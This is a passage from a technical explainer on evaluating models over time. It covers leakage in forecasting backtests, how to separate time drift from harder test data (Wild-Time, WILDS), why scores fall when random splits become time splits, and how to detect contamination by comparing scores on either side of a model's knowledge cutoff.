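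A drop in performance after the cutoff isn't enough to measure $B$, because a model also has more legitimate knowledge about the period near its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to separate the effects. One is to look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. The other is to compare the model with a control model that can't have learned any of the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. For example, suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22. The tested model's score worsens by 0.03 more than the control's, so its adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

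They checked these methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of one Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. The inflation was about zero for questions without such documents and rose to 0.063 for questions with 64 documents each. The jump at the planted cutoff was 0.052, about twice the average inflation of 0.024 per question. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" and hurt it on later questions. A jump is therefore not a suitable correction for the score of a whole backtest.

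Zhang and Stadie found one clear jump among current models, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They compared its backtest with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. The jump was 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models gave 0.034, which was not statistically significant. Five other models had scores that seemed to show leakage, but they showed no significant inflation when compared with a control. Those tests could reliably detect only inflation above roughly 0.05 to 0.10, so smaller leaks remain possible.

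### A checklist

| Possible leak | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Early resolution reveals the answer | Remove questions whose deadline falls after the test date and compare the scores. |
| The wording reveals the answer | Train a small classifier on earlier questions, without search, and see whether it beats guessing on later ones. |
| The answer was public before its recorded date | Search for reports of the outcome from on or before the forecast date. |
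| Someone revised the values | Compare a sample with the original documents, then repeat the test with point-in-time data. |
| Training labels settled after the boundary | Retrain with the labels known at the boundary and mark both versions against settled labels. |
| Features contain later knowledge | Date the sources of the most useful features and repeat the test without the late ones. Investigate any feature that does better under a time split than a random one. |
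| Web pages contain later facts | Check the full text of the results, have people review a sample of both flagged and passed pages, and compare scores with and without the flagged pages. |
| Search rankings reflect later events | Compare the results with a word-count ranking of the same archive. |
| The model remembers outcomes | Turn search off, then look for a jump at the cutoff or compare the model with a clean control. |

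## Separating the effect of time from harder test data

A model can pass all these checks and still score lower on later data than on earlier data. The model may have gone out of date, or the later items may be harder for any model, including one trained on data from the same months. For example, if the water company's customers start sending one-line messages from their phones, even a model trained on such messages will have less information to work with.

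A change in the mix of labels can also lower the score. Suppose the company's model sorts 95% of leak reports and 80% of billing complaints correctly, and these are the only two kinds of message. If billing complaints rise from 30% of messages to 60%, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 86%, even though the model sorts each kind as accurately as before. The company can check for this by scoring each kind separately, or by averaging the later scores for each kind, weighted by its share of the earlier messages.

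The cause of a decline is hard to identify from the scores alone, as the fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) show. Over four successive periods, the F1 score of a detector that was not retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained detectors scored only 6.4% to 9.5% higher, so most of the fall remained after retraining. The steepest decline came as the share of fraud dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%, which by itself tends to lower F1. That change is too small to explain the whole fall, so the later frauds were probably harder to detect as well.

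### Keeping the test items the same

The most common comparison uses an ID test, with held-out items from the training period. It is convenient because the developer can test one model twice, but the two scores come from different items. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts between hospitals, countries, years and so on, recommend keeping the test items the same and changing the training data instead. They describe two ways to do this:

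- **Test-to-test.** Train a second model on other data from the later period, and test both models on the same later items. If the items are hard, they are hard for both models. A fair comparison needs as much later training data as earlier data, and Koh and colleagues did not have enough for any of their ten main datasets.
- **Mixed split.** Train the second model on data from all periods. Koh and colleagues replace some of the earlier training items with later ones, so that the total stays about the same. This needs much less later data.

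Their results on Yelp reviews, which they left out of the main benchmark, show why the choice of comparison matters. They trained a text model on a million reviews from 2006 to 2013 to predict star ratings. It scored 71.4% on reviews from the training years and 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2019, so the usual comparison would suggest that it improved over time. But on reviews from 2018, a model trained on the later years scored 79.6%, while the older model scored 76.7%. The later reviews were easier to rate, but the older model was still slightly out of date.

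The same control can also rule out a shift. Koh and colleagues tried to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training only on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not improve it. They concluded that the data for those groups was noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

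### Wild-Time

In 2022, Yao and colleagues used both an ID test and a mixed split in Wild-Time, which has six tasks. Two use the yearbook portraits and paper titles. Another two involve sorting satellite images into 62 types of land use and HuffPost headlines into 11 news categories. The last two use hospital records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital and whether they will be readmitted within 15 days.

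The main protocol splits each dataset at one fixed point in time and reports the average and worst scores across the test periods. A second protocol, for data streams, updates the model at each period and tests it on the next ten years for the portraits, six for the satellite images and three for the headlines.

With the fixed boundary and ordinary training, the scores were:

| Task | Training years | Test years | ID score | Time-split score | Drop |
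|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 |
| Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.67 |
| Hospital deaths | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.00 |
| HuffPost headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 |
| Paper titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 |

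Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for hospital deaths, where they are AUC times 100. The paper gives conflicting date boundaries for the satellite images, so the table uses the years that match the paper's counts of training and test items.

Scores did not always fall steadily as the test data got further from the split date. Models trained on portraits up to 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

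Yao and colleagues also tried twelve methods that might make a model more robust. Some train on the periods in date order, some aim to reduce the model's reliance on features that differ between periods, and one averages the model's parameters during training. None consistently beat ordinary training, which ignores dates and minimises the average error.

Elastic weight consolidation trains in date order while limiting changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier periods. It had the best scores on paper titles (50.40) and readmission (66.40), but on satellite images and hospital deaths it scored about ten points below ordinary training. On the headlines, the best method gained less than a point. The data-stream results mostly led to the same conclusions.

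Elastic weight consolidation still produced a substantial gain on paper titles. Its ID score was 51.34 and its drop was under one point, compared with 7.84 points for ordinary training. About 2.4 points of the reduction in the drop came from a lower ID score, and the other 4.5 came from a higher score on later titles. A developer who compares methods only by the size of the drop would count the lower ID score as progress too.

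### Dividing the drop in two

The mixed split makes it possible to divide the total drop. If $S_{ID}$, $S_{mix}$ and $S_{time}$ are the scores on the ID test, the mixed split and the time split, then

$$S_{ID} - S_{time} = (S_{ID} - S_{mix}) + (S_{mix} - S_{time}).$$

The first difference estimates how much harder the later items are, since the mixed model has trained on data from their period and still scores lower on them. The second estimates the effect of the shift, which is what a model loses by having no training data from the later period. For the HuffPost headlines, the mixed score was 78.11, so

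$$8.98 = (79.40 - 78.11) + (78.11 - 70.42) = 1.29 + 7.69.$$

About 86% of the drop is therefore due to the shift, by this estimate. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

| Task | Mixed score | Drop from difficulty | Drop from shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 94.57 | 3.42 | 15.07 |
| Satellite images | 57.80 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| Hospital readmission | 57.18 | 15.82 | −4.15 |
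| Hospital deaths | 91.00 | −0.11 | 18.11 |
| HuffPost headlines | 78.11 | 1.29 | 7.69 |
| Paper titles | 52.12 | 1.66 | 6.18 |

On hospital readmission, the model with training data from the test period scored 4.15 points lower than the model trained on the time split, so the control does not support a shift effect for that task. Yao and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the mixed split beat the time split by a large margin on every task.

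The result doesn't rule out an effect of time either. The time-split score for readmission had a standard deviation of 3.45 over three training runs. If the mixed score varied as much, the 95% margin on the difference between the two averages would be at least 5.5 points, so chance could explain the result. The estimate for hospital deaths is also imprecise, because the time-split score had a standard deviation of 8.96.

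For the portraits, the comparison with the mixed split lists a time-split score of 81.98 for ordinary training, but the main results give 79.50. The main results list 81.98 for another method, which fine-tunes the model on each year in turn, so its use in the comparison may be a copying error. The drop from the shift would be 12.59 points with 81.98, instead of 15.07 with 79.50.

### What can distort a mixed split

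The mixed model may do well for reasons that have little to do with change over time. A news site often publishes several headlines about one event in the same week. A mixed split can put some of these in the training data and others in the test set, so the model may recognise the event. This raises the mixed score and makes the shift look larger than it is. To prevent this, a developer can keep all the items about one event on the same side of the split, or leave out training items from the same weeks as the test items.

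The mixed model may also have been trained on more data. Yao and colleagues merged the training data from all periods and don't mention cutting it back to the original size. By their counts, merging would raise the number of training headlines from 35,558 to 57,514 and more than double the number of portraits. The extra data probably mattered less for the paper titles, because training used 384,000 titles (6,000 steps of 64 each) and the time split alone had over a million. The replacement method that Koh and colleagues use avoids this problem.

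Test items must also stay out of the mixed training set. Wild-Time's original test set contains every item from the later years, and the training data for those years is a random 90% of the same items. If Yao and colleagues merged all the training data and tested on the full original test set, as their description implies, the mixed model had already trained on most of its test items. This seems not to have happened, since the mixed model scored below the ID result of 79.40, and a model tested mostly on its own training headlines would probably have scored above it. But the paper doesn't explain how they kept the test items out of the training data.

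A mixed split can also make the shift look too small. The mixed model has to fit every period at once, even when the correct answer has changed. Without dates as input, it can't assign "neural network attack" to one category for older titles and another for later ones. Some of its errors on later titles therefore come from fitting the older ones, but the calculation attributes them to the later titles being harder. A test-to-test comparison avoids this because the second model trains only on later data.

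### Why Wild-Time's average is not typical

Yao and colleagues admitted only datasets with large drops, and also chose each boundary to make the drop large. For each dataset, they tried boundaries that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, and kept the one with the largest gap between the ID and OOD scores. Wild-Time is therefore useful for comparing methods on data where time matters, but its average drop isn't an estimate of the drop a developer should expect on a new dataset.

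Yao and colleagues describe two datasets that they left out. One was for a rain-forecasting task, where the mixed split scored 47.56% and the time split 46.08%, which they did not consider a clear gap. The other was for predicting how strongly a candidate drug will bind to its target molecule. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.724 with the mixed split and 0.357 with the time split. They excluded this task because the drop was too sudden and they wanted gradual change. Their selection therefore removed at least one very large drop as well as a small one.

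The abstract gives the average drop as 20%, which is more than the main results support. The six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the ID scores. Using the worst test period for each task instead gives 17.7 points, or 22%. *Drift Happens*, a later paper, repeats the figure of roughly 20% for the paper-title task, where the main results show a drop of 7.84 points, or 15%.

Koh and colleagues found much smaller effects in customer reviews. On Amazon reviews, they trained one model on the years 2000 to 2013 and a second on 2014 to 2018. The second did better in every later year, but by at most 1.1%. On Yelp, the largest drop they report is 3.1%, for 2018, although the rounded scores differ by only 2.9 points. Words of praise and complaint may change less than the subjects of the news. These results aren't typical either, since Koh and colleagues present them as examples of shifts that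 reduced performance only slightly.

The average drop can also be small when the drop for part of the data is large. WILDS includes a version of the satellite task that scores each model on the region of the world where it does worst. Worst-region accuracy was 48.6% with the mixed split and 32.3% with the time split, a gap of 16.3 points. The gap in average accuracy in Wild-Time was 3.73 points. The two benchmarks divide the images differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a developer whose users live in many places should calculate the drop for each region.

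### A reference model for each period

With enough data, a developer can train a reference model for every period instead of one for the whole test set. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use this to reinterpret two of Wild-Time's tasks. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy on period $\tau$ of a model trained on period $t$, they calculate

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

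which is the share of the reference model's accuracy that the older model keeps. (The excess loss for web text makes the same kind of correction by subtraction.)

On yearbook portraits around 1970, one of Iovine and colleagues' methods scored about 99% in-distribution and about 77% on later portraits. The later score was about 90% of the reference models' accuracy, so the reference models must have scored about 86% (77/0.90). By that estimate, harder portraits account for 13 of the 22 points lost and the shift over time for the other 9. Iovine and colleagues also plotted features of the portraits and found that the two genders overlapped more in later decades.

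The mixed split gave nearly the opposite result, with most of the drop due to the shift. Differences in methods and test years may explain part of the disagreement. Another likely reason is that a reference model trained on one period has little data. The dataset has only about 500 portraits a year in the early 1970s, for example. If the reference model does badly because it has too few examples, the older model looks better by comparison, and the accuracy lost to the lack of training data is wrongly attributed to harder test data.

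On the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues got an average in-distribution accuracy of 31.9% with ordinary training on single years. Yao and colleagues' model, trained on eleven earlier years, scored 54.07% on later images. A single-year model is therefore far from the best achievable, and it makes a poor reference unless each period has plenty of data.

*Drift Happens* trains each model on all the data up to a cutoff, so models with later cutoffs have more training data. It tests every model on every period. Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same period keeps the test items the same, much as a mixed split does. But the study's main summary subtracts the average score on future periods from the average in-distribution (ID) score, so differences in difficulty between periods can still affect it.

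By that measure, most models that sorted research papers into seven subjects lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC. These models processed the papers with pretrained language models, which had probably already learned much of the later vocabulary, so the small drop is weak evidence that the subject matter changed little.

When a prompt has no single correct answer, a judge can compare two models' outputs. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They sorted the prompts by date into twelve periods, which they call months, and fine-tuned two copies of a base model on the same number of examples. One copy's examples ended at an earlier month, while the other's continued through the test month. GPT-4o then judged which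 copy gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts from the test month.

One test used prompts from month 7 to compare a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 with one trained on months 0 to 7. The older model lost 53% of the comparisons and tied 15%. Harder prompts can't explain this, because both models answered the same ones. But the loss rate measures only how often the newer model's answer was better, not how much better it was.

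The newer model may also have had better examples to learn from. Seegmiller and Preum used the OpenAI models' original replies as training answers, and those models may have improved during the year. Some of the newer model's wins could therefore come from better training answers rather than more familiar prompts. Regenerating all the training answers with a single model would remove this difference.

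## How far scores fall when a random split is replaced by a time split

A mixed split needs labelled data from the later period and a second training run, so many researchers make a simpler comparison. They score a model on a random split and on a time split of the same dataset. The drop from the random split to the time split was 33 F1 points for the DREBIN detector in TESSERACT, and a median of about 7 AUC points for predicting liver side effects of drugs. In other studies, the drop ranges from zero to more than 60 points.

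Replacing a random split with a time split changes which items are in the test set, so one test set may be harder than the other. It also removes training items that were close in time to the test items, such as other posts about the same event or a reading taken one second earlier by the same instrument. In several of the studies with large drops, losing these items probably lowers scores more than any change in the world does.

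### Rumours on social media

The researchers behind *It's about Time*, the rumour study, compared the two kinds of split on four datasets. The models had to tell rumours from non-rumours using only the text of each post. The models included logistic regression, which adds up weights for words and short phrases, and BERT, a language model from 2018 that the researchers fine-tuned. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes:

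| Dataset | Posts | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, time | BERT, random | BERT, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 742 | 85.0 | 56.4 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 410 | 89.3 | 48.7 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 80.9 | 63.9 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

The time-split scores for Twitter 16 and Weibo come from the stratified chronological split. BERT's 91.2 on Weibo may be a misprint for 92.2, since its precision and recall were 92.3 and 92.2.

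Random guessing would score about 50, so BERT lost nearly all its advantage over guessing on the two Twitter datasets. In the researchers' error analysis for Twitter 15, BERT labelled 85 of the 148 later posts correctly, fewer than the 96 it would have got right by calling every post a non-rumour.

A change in the mix of labels doesn't explain the fall. Rumours made up half of the random test set for Twitter 15 and 35% of the later one. But when the stratified split restored the even mix, BERT scored 52.8, almost the same as without stratification.

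Near-copies explain little of it either. The researchers counted a test post as similar to a training post if the edit distance between them was within a threshold of 20 characters, or roughly two or three words. For example, two tweets about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker differed only in using "who" or "that". In Twitter 15, near-copies made up 35 of the 149 posts in the random test set (23%) but only 3 of the 148 in the chronological one (2%). BERT got all 35 right under the random split. Subtracting the near-copies from the counts for both splits gives these accuracies:

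| Dataset | Random, all posts | Time, all posts | Random, no near-copies | Time, no near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 91.9% | 57.4% | 89.5% (102 of 114) | 57.9% (84 of 145) |
| Twitter 16 | 94.0% | 58.5% | 93.0% (53 of 57) | 57.9% (44 of 76) |
| PHEME | 87.1% | 74.1% | 86.1% (844 of 980) | 73.6% (826 of 1,122) |
| Weibo | 93.0% | 89.4% | 92.4% (743 of 804) | 89.7% (800 of 892) |

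On Twitter 15, the gap shrinks only from 34.5 points to 31.5. On the other datasets it shrinks by less than a point.

The most likely remaining cause of the drop is that posts in the random training and test sets share topics. Most posts about a rumour appear within a short time and have the same label, so a model trained on a few of them can label the rest by recognising the topic. A threshold of 20 characters would miss most posts that tell the same story in different words.

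A further test on PHEME, whose posts come from nine news events, supports this explanation. The researchers held out each event in turn, ignoring the dates. BERT scored 70.7, compared with 73.7 under the time split and 84.8 under the random split. Logistic regression scored 63.2, compared with 63.9 and 80.9. Splitting by event therefore lowered scores about as much as splitting by time, although BERT's scores varied widely between events.

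The researchers suggest that time matters more in small datasets, since the two with only hundreds of posts had the largest drops. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences, and size does not explain why BERT lost 11 points on PHEME but only 4 on Weibo, which is smaller. Weibo's drop may be small because its non-rumours came from news media, so BERT could partly rely on the style of the source, which changes more slowly than the subjects of rumours.

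*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) used a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicate articles, then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its F1 score was 0.999 with a random split and 0.992 with a time split, but only 0.689 on topics absent from training, even after Verma matched the share of fake articles to that in the original test. The score probably fell so little over time because the two groups of publishers kept their house styles, so the time-split score is poor evidence that the model could recognise false stories about new subjects.

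### Training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest

If scores fell because the world had moved on, reversing the dates might be expected to help. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, tried this on five datasets. Their forward split is an ordinary time split, while their backward split trains on the newest 70% of posts and tests on the oldest 20%. BERT's accuracy was:

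| Dataset | Classes | Random | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 4 | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Twitter 16 | 4 | 59.8% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Weibo 16 | 2 | 91.8% | 88.9% | 80.9% |
| Weibo 20 | 2 | 92.0% | 73.8% | 89.8% |
| Sun-MM | 2 | 83.9% | 70.8% | 80.7% |

(Weibo 16 is the Weibo dataset from the earlier study. The Twitter scores are lower than before partly because the models had to choose among four classes.)

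The backward split, which trains on newer posts and tests on older ones, also lowered the score on all five datasets. On Twitter 15, the direction of the split made no difference. A model trained on newer posts hasn't gone out of date, so a drop under a time split doesn't by itself show that a model is out of date. Separating the periods in either direction removes the topics shared by the training and test posts.

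The direction of the split mattered on the other datasets, but not consistently. On Weibo 20, the forward split lowered the score by 18 points and the backward split by only 2, while on Weibo 16 the backward split lowered it more. Mu and colleagues suggest that models learn rumours that recur, which could help a model trained on newer posts recognise older versions. That doesn't explain the Weibo 16 result. The two directions also use different test posts, so the posts at one end of a dataset may simply be harder to classify.

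A developer can use a backward split as a control with little extra work. If it lowers the score as much as the forward split does, the drop probably comes mainly from separating the periods. If only the forward score falls, new subjects or a change in the task become more likely causes, though harder test items could also explain the drop.

Mu and colleagues also used Jaccard similarity to measure how much the vocabularies of the training and test posts overlapped. Random splits always had more overlap than time splits, and overlap correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.865). But this correlation is inflated because it pools datasets with different languages and numbers of classes. Within Sun-MM, the forward split had slightly more overlap than the backward split (14.0% against 13.4%), yet its accuracy was 10 points lower.

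Other inputs were less tied to the topic. A model given only the comments under each Weibo 16 post scored 92.9% with the random split and 93.8% with the forward split. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "truth", whatever the rumour was about. But on Weibo 20, the score for the same kind of model fell from 92.5% to 85.1%. Some of these comments may have been posted after fact-checkers debunked the rumour, and such comments would not help detect it early.

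### Newspaper articles and advert clicks

Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, found almost no drop in scores when fine-tuning models to recognise newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. Human readers had labelled 10,393 American articles from 1900 to 2012. In the random split, the 1,040 test articles came from the whole period. In the time split, the models were trained on articles up to 2005 and tested on 818 later ones. Longformer, a model built for long documents, scored an F1 of 76.65 with the random split and 77.07 with the time split. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.52 and 77.16.

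These results don't rule out an effect of time, because, as Hartley notes, the two test sets contain different articles. Longformer's AUC rose from 85.0 to 89.8 under the time split, which suggests that the later articles were easier to classify. The share of articles about policy uncertainty fell from 45% to 39%, which tends to lower F1. The F1 scores may therefore be nearly equal because differences cancelled out.

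The drop also depended on how much of each article the model read. The scores above are for inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. With 512 tokens, Llama's F1 fell from 76.6 on the random split to 72.1 on the time split. But with titles alone, Longformer's F1 rose from 57.1 on the random split to 62.1 on the time split.

Another of Hartley's results is closer to a comparison on the same items. Hartley built a quarterly index of uncertainty from each model's labels and compared it with an index built from the human labels. From 2006 on, the correlation was 0.80 for the Longformer trained on the random split and 0.70 for the one trained on the time split. For Llama, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.71. The Longformer trained on the random split had trained on most of the articles in the index, so its advantage may come from memory.

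The task may also be unusually stable. The readers applied one definition to the whole century, and the training data covered wars, crises and many changes of government. The later articles probably differed less from the training data than a new rumour differs from a few hundred older ones.

How far scores fall can depend a lot on which days are used, as a study of advert clicks shows. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained three models to predict clicks on adverts, using 40 million advert views from ten days in October 2014. For the time splits, Liu trained the models on two five-day windows, the second starting a day after the first, and tested them on each of the four days that followed.

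On the day after the first window, random splits gave an AUC 0.0135 to 0.0163 higher than the time split, across three models and three training runs. On the day after the second window, the difference in the main run was close to zero (−0.0009 to 0.0008). Part of the first difference may come from training size, since the random split had 20% more training data than the first window but only 1% more than the second. But two and three days after the second test day, the random split's AUC was again higher, by 0.0087 to 0.0189. Testing on a single day could therefore have shown either a clear drop or none.

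How far scores fall also depends on the measure. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the adverts, but advertisers also use the predicted probabilities to decide how much to bid. Liu grouped the predictions by size and measured the average gap between predicted and actual click rates. For logistic regression, this gap was 0.0051 with the random split, 0.0092 on the day after the first window and 0.0097 on the day after the second. The random split therefore understated this error by about half, even on the day when it made no difference to the ranking.

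The choice between micro and macro F1 can have a similar effect. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a replication of a 2023 experiment by Stepanova and Ross. In a task with six classes, the time split lowered micro F1, which counts every item equally, from 84.9 to 83.0, and macro F1, which counts every class equally, from 73.7 to 67.3. Macro F1 fell further because performance dropped most on the rarer classes.

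### When the split changes which method wins

In Liu's first comparison, all three models lost about the same amount of AUC, so their ranking did not change. In several other studies, the method that scored best on a random split was not the best on later data.

Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026), in *RecallRisk-BERT*, report the largest change. They used 54,165 records of medical device recalls from 2002 to 2025 to predict how serious each recall was and what had caused it. They compared LightGBM, a decision-tree method, with PubMedBERT, a language model pre-trained on medical text, and with their own model, which adds facts about the device to PubMedBERT and predicts both outcomes together. The macro F1 scores were:

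| Model | Severity, random | Severity, time | Cause, random | Cause, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.856 | 0.358 | 0.798 | 0.184 |
| RecallRisk-BERT | 0.852 | 0.458 | 0.710 | 0.278 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.806 | 0.494 | 0.726 | 0.292 |

LightGBM went from first to last on both tasks. Its severity score on the later records was close to what a model could get by always choosing the middle class. About 87.5% of all recalls belong to that class, so always choosing it would score about 0.31 if the later records had the same mix.

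The study doesn't separate the reasons for these drops. One recall can produce several records with the same stated reason, such as one for each size of a catheter, and a random split by record would put some of them in training and others in the test set. The labels may also have changed with age. The "unknown" category of causes includes recalls still under investigation, which are probably more common among recent records.

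The same thing can happen with measurements from a single machine. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) predicts a Canadian coast guard ship's fuel use from readings taken every second. Under a random split, the training set contained readings taken moments before or after nearly every test reading. A chronological split reversed the ranking of the two families of model. The ensembles of decision trees had similar training and test scores under the random split, but under the chronological split they did much worse on the later readings than on their training data. Repeating the random split ten times could not reveal the problem, because every repeat put neighbouring readings in both the training and test sets.

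*TabReD*, the benchmark of dated tables, makes a better-controlled comparison, using three time splits and three random splits with equal numbers of training, validation and test items. XGBoost, another decision-tree method, had a smaller lead over simple neural networks under time splits on six of the eight datasets. *TabReD* suggests that tree methods may be less robust to change, or may exploit leakage between neighbouring periods. But XGBoost still had the best average rank of any single model in the benchmark's main test, which uses a time split.

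Retrieval models, which predict by looking up similar training items, did worse on *TabReD* than on older benchmarks, where they had beaten decision trees. The two retrieval models had average ranks of 6.0 and 5.6, behind a plain neural network at 5.0. This may be because old examples are less useful for predicting later ones, though *TabReD* also has more and noisier columns than the older benchmarks.

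How models rank on later data also depends on how the developer chooses the validation set. When Cai and Ye used random validation, TabM, a neural network that averages several predictions, had the best average rank. When they used their own date-based validation split, CatBoost, a decision-tree method, came first and TabM fell behind XGBoost too. In their detailed results, random validation improved the plain neural network by 4.3% and the two retrieval models by 2.0% and 2.5%, which doesn't support their statement that retrieval models gained most. These gains don't measure how much a random *test* set inflates a score, because the test period never changed.

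When the top-ranked model changes under a time split, the cause may be unrelated to dates. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a pre-trained model for tables that ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark with random, grouped and temporal splits. Tuned ensembles of simple neural networks do better on the temporal datasets, but those datasets also tend to be larger. On the temporal datasets with at most 100,000 rows, the new model matches the best alternatives.

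Pre-trained language models don't always hold up better than simpler models under time splits either. In *It's about Time*, BERT's lead over logistic regression grew from 4 points to 10 on PHEME and from 1 to 10 on Weibo under time splits. BERT fell slightly behind on both Twitter datasets, so the paper's claim that the pre-trained models beat logistic regression on every benchmark under chronological splits is wrong. The researchers note that these models were trained after the posts were written, so part of their lead may come from earlier exposure.

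### What predicts a large drop

The table lists the comparisons from the largest drop to the smallest, with all scores multiplied by 100:

| Field | Model | Measure | Random split | Time split | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device recalls, cause | LightGBM | Macro F1 | 79.8 | 18.4 | Possibly related records and the share of unresolved causes |
| Rumours, Twitter 16 | BERT | Macro F1 | 91.5 | 47.2 | Shared topics; classes come from different periods |
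| Rumours, Twitter 15 | BERT | Macro F1 | 87.9 | 52.9 | Shared topics and label mix |
| Device recalls, severity | PubMedBERT | Macro F1 | 80.6 | 49.4 | Possibly related records |
| Rumours, PHEME | BERT | Macro F1 | 84.8 | 73.7 | Shared events and label mix |
| Rumours, Weibo | BERT | Macro F1 | 91.2 | 87.5 | Shared topics; classes come from different periods |
| Advert clicks, first window | Logistic regression | AUC | 74.6 | 73.2 | 20% more training data in the random split |
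| Real and fake news | DistilBERT | F1 | 99.9 | 99.2 | Publishers' styles stayed distinct |
| Newspaper articles | Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | 77.5 | 77.2 | Different test articles and label mix |
| Advert clicks, second window | Logistic regression | AUC | 74.6 | 74.6 | A different test day |
| Newspaper articles | Longformer | F1 | 76.7 | 77.1 | Different test articles and label mix |

Points of AUC and F1 are not interchangeable, and the room for a drop depends on how far a model was above guessing. One way to compare drops is to calculate the share of that advantage that the model loses:

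$$\frac{S_{random} - S_{time}}{S_{random} - S_{guess}}.$$

When a time split replaced the random split, BERT lost 35.0 of the 37.9 points it had scored above the guessing score of 50 on Twitter 15, or 92%. Logistic regression lost 1.35 of its 24.55 points above guessing on the advert click data, or about 5%.

The best-supported predictor of a large drop is having many items from the same event that share a label and are close together in time. The water company can check how much this matters by randomly assigning whole events, such as all the messages about one burst pipe, to training or testing. If that lowers the score as much as the time split does, as it did for PHEME, most of the drop comes from shared events. For machine readings, whole days or voyages can replace events.

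Drops also tend to be larger when the clues to the right answer belong to a particular period. A name in a rumour soon stops being a useful clue, while a news agency's style can remain one for years. Training on data from many periods probably also reduces the drop, since the model is less likely to depend on any one of them. The evidence for this is weaker, because the newspaper study differs from the rumour studies in much more than the length of its training period.

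The size of the drop also depends on the method and the measure. Scores fell more for decision trees than for the other methods in the recall, ship and table studies, possibly because decision trees are good at exploiting close matches in the training data. Macro F1 magnifies a drop that occurs mainly in rare classes, and AUC can miss a change in the accuracy of predicted probabilities.

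## Comparing scores before and after a cutoff to detect contamination

An evaluator who tests a company's model usually can't retrain it or search its training data, but can sort the test items by release date and check whether the same model scores lower on items released after its knowledge cutoff. Many researchers read such a drop as a sign that the model had memorised earlier items.

### What the inference assumes

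The inference rests on three premises:

1. The cutoff date is right, so the training data may include the earlier items but not the later ones.
2. Training on an item, or on text that gives away its answer, raises the model's score on the item as the test words it.
3. Without that exposure, the model would have scored the same on both sides of the cutoff. The later items must be no harder than the earlier ones, and they must not require knowledge that is newer than the model.

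If the second premise fails, a contaminated benchmark may show no drop. If the third fails, a clean one may show a large drop. With a correct cutoff date, the drop is a sum of three effects:

$$S_{before} - S_{after} = C + H + K,$$

where $C$ is the gain from contamination on the earlier items, $H$ is the loss because the later items are harder, and $K$ is the loss because the model's knowledge is out of date. $H$ is negative if the later items are easier, and can then hide a positive $C$.

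Medical questions show why $K$ matters. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set. The paper attributes the lower scores to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that it had solved all ten easy Codeforces problems he tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 8,100 Codeforces problems and 837 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles. Both models had a stated cutoff of September 2021.

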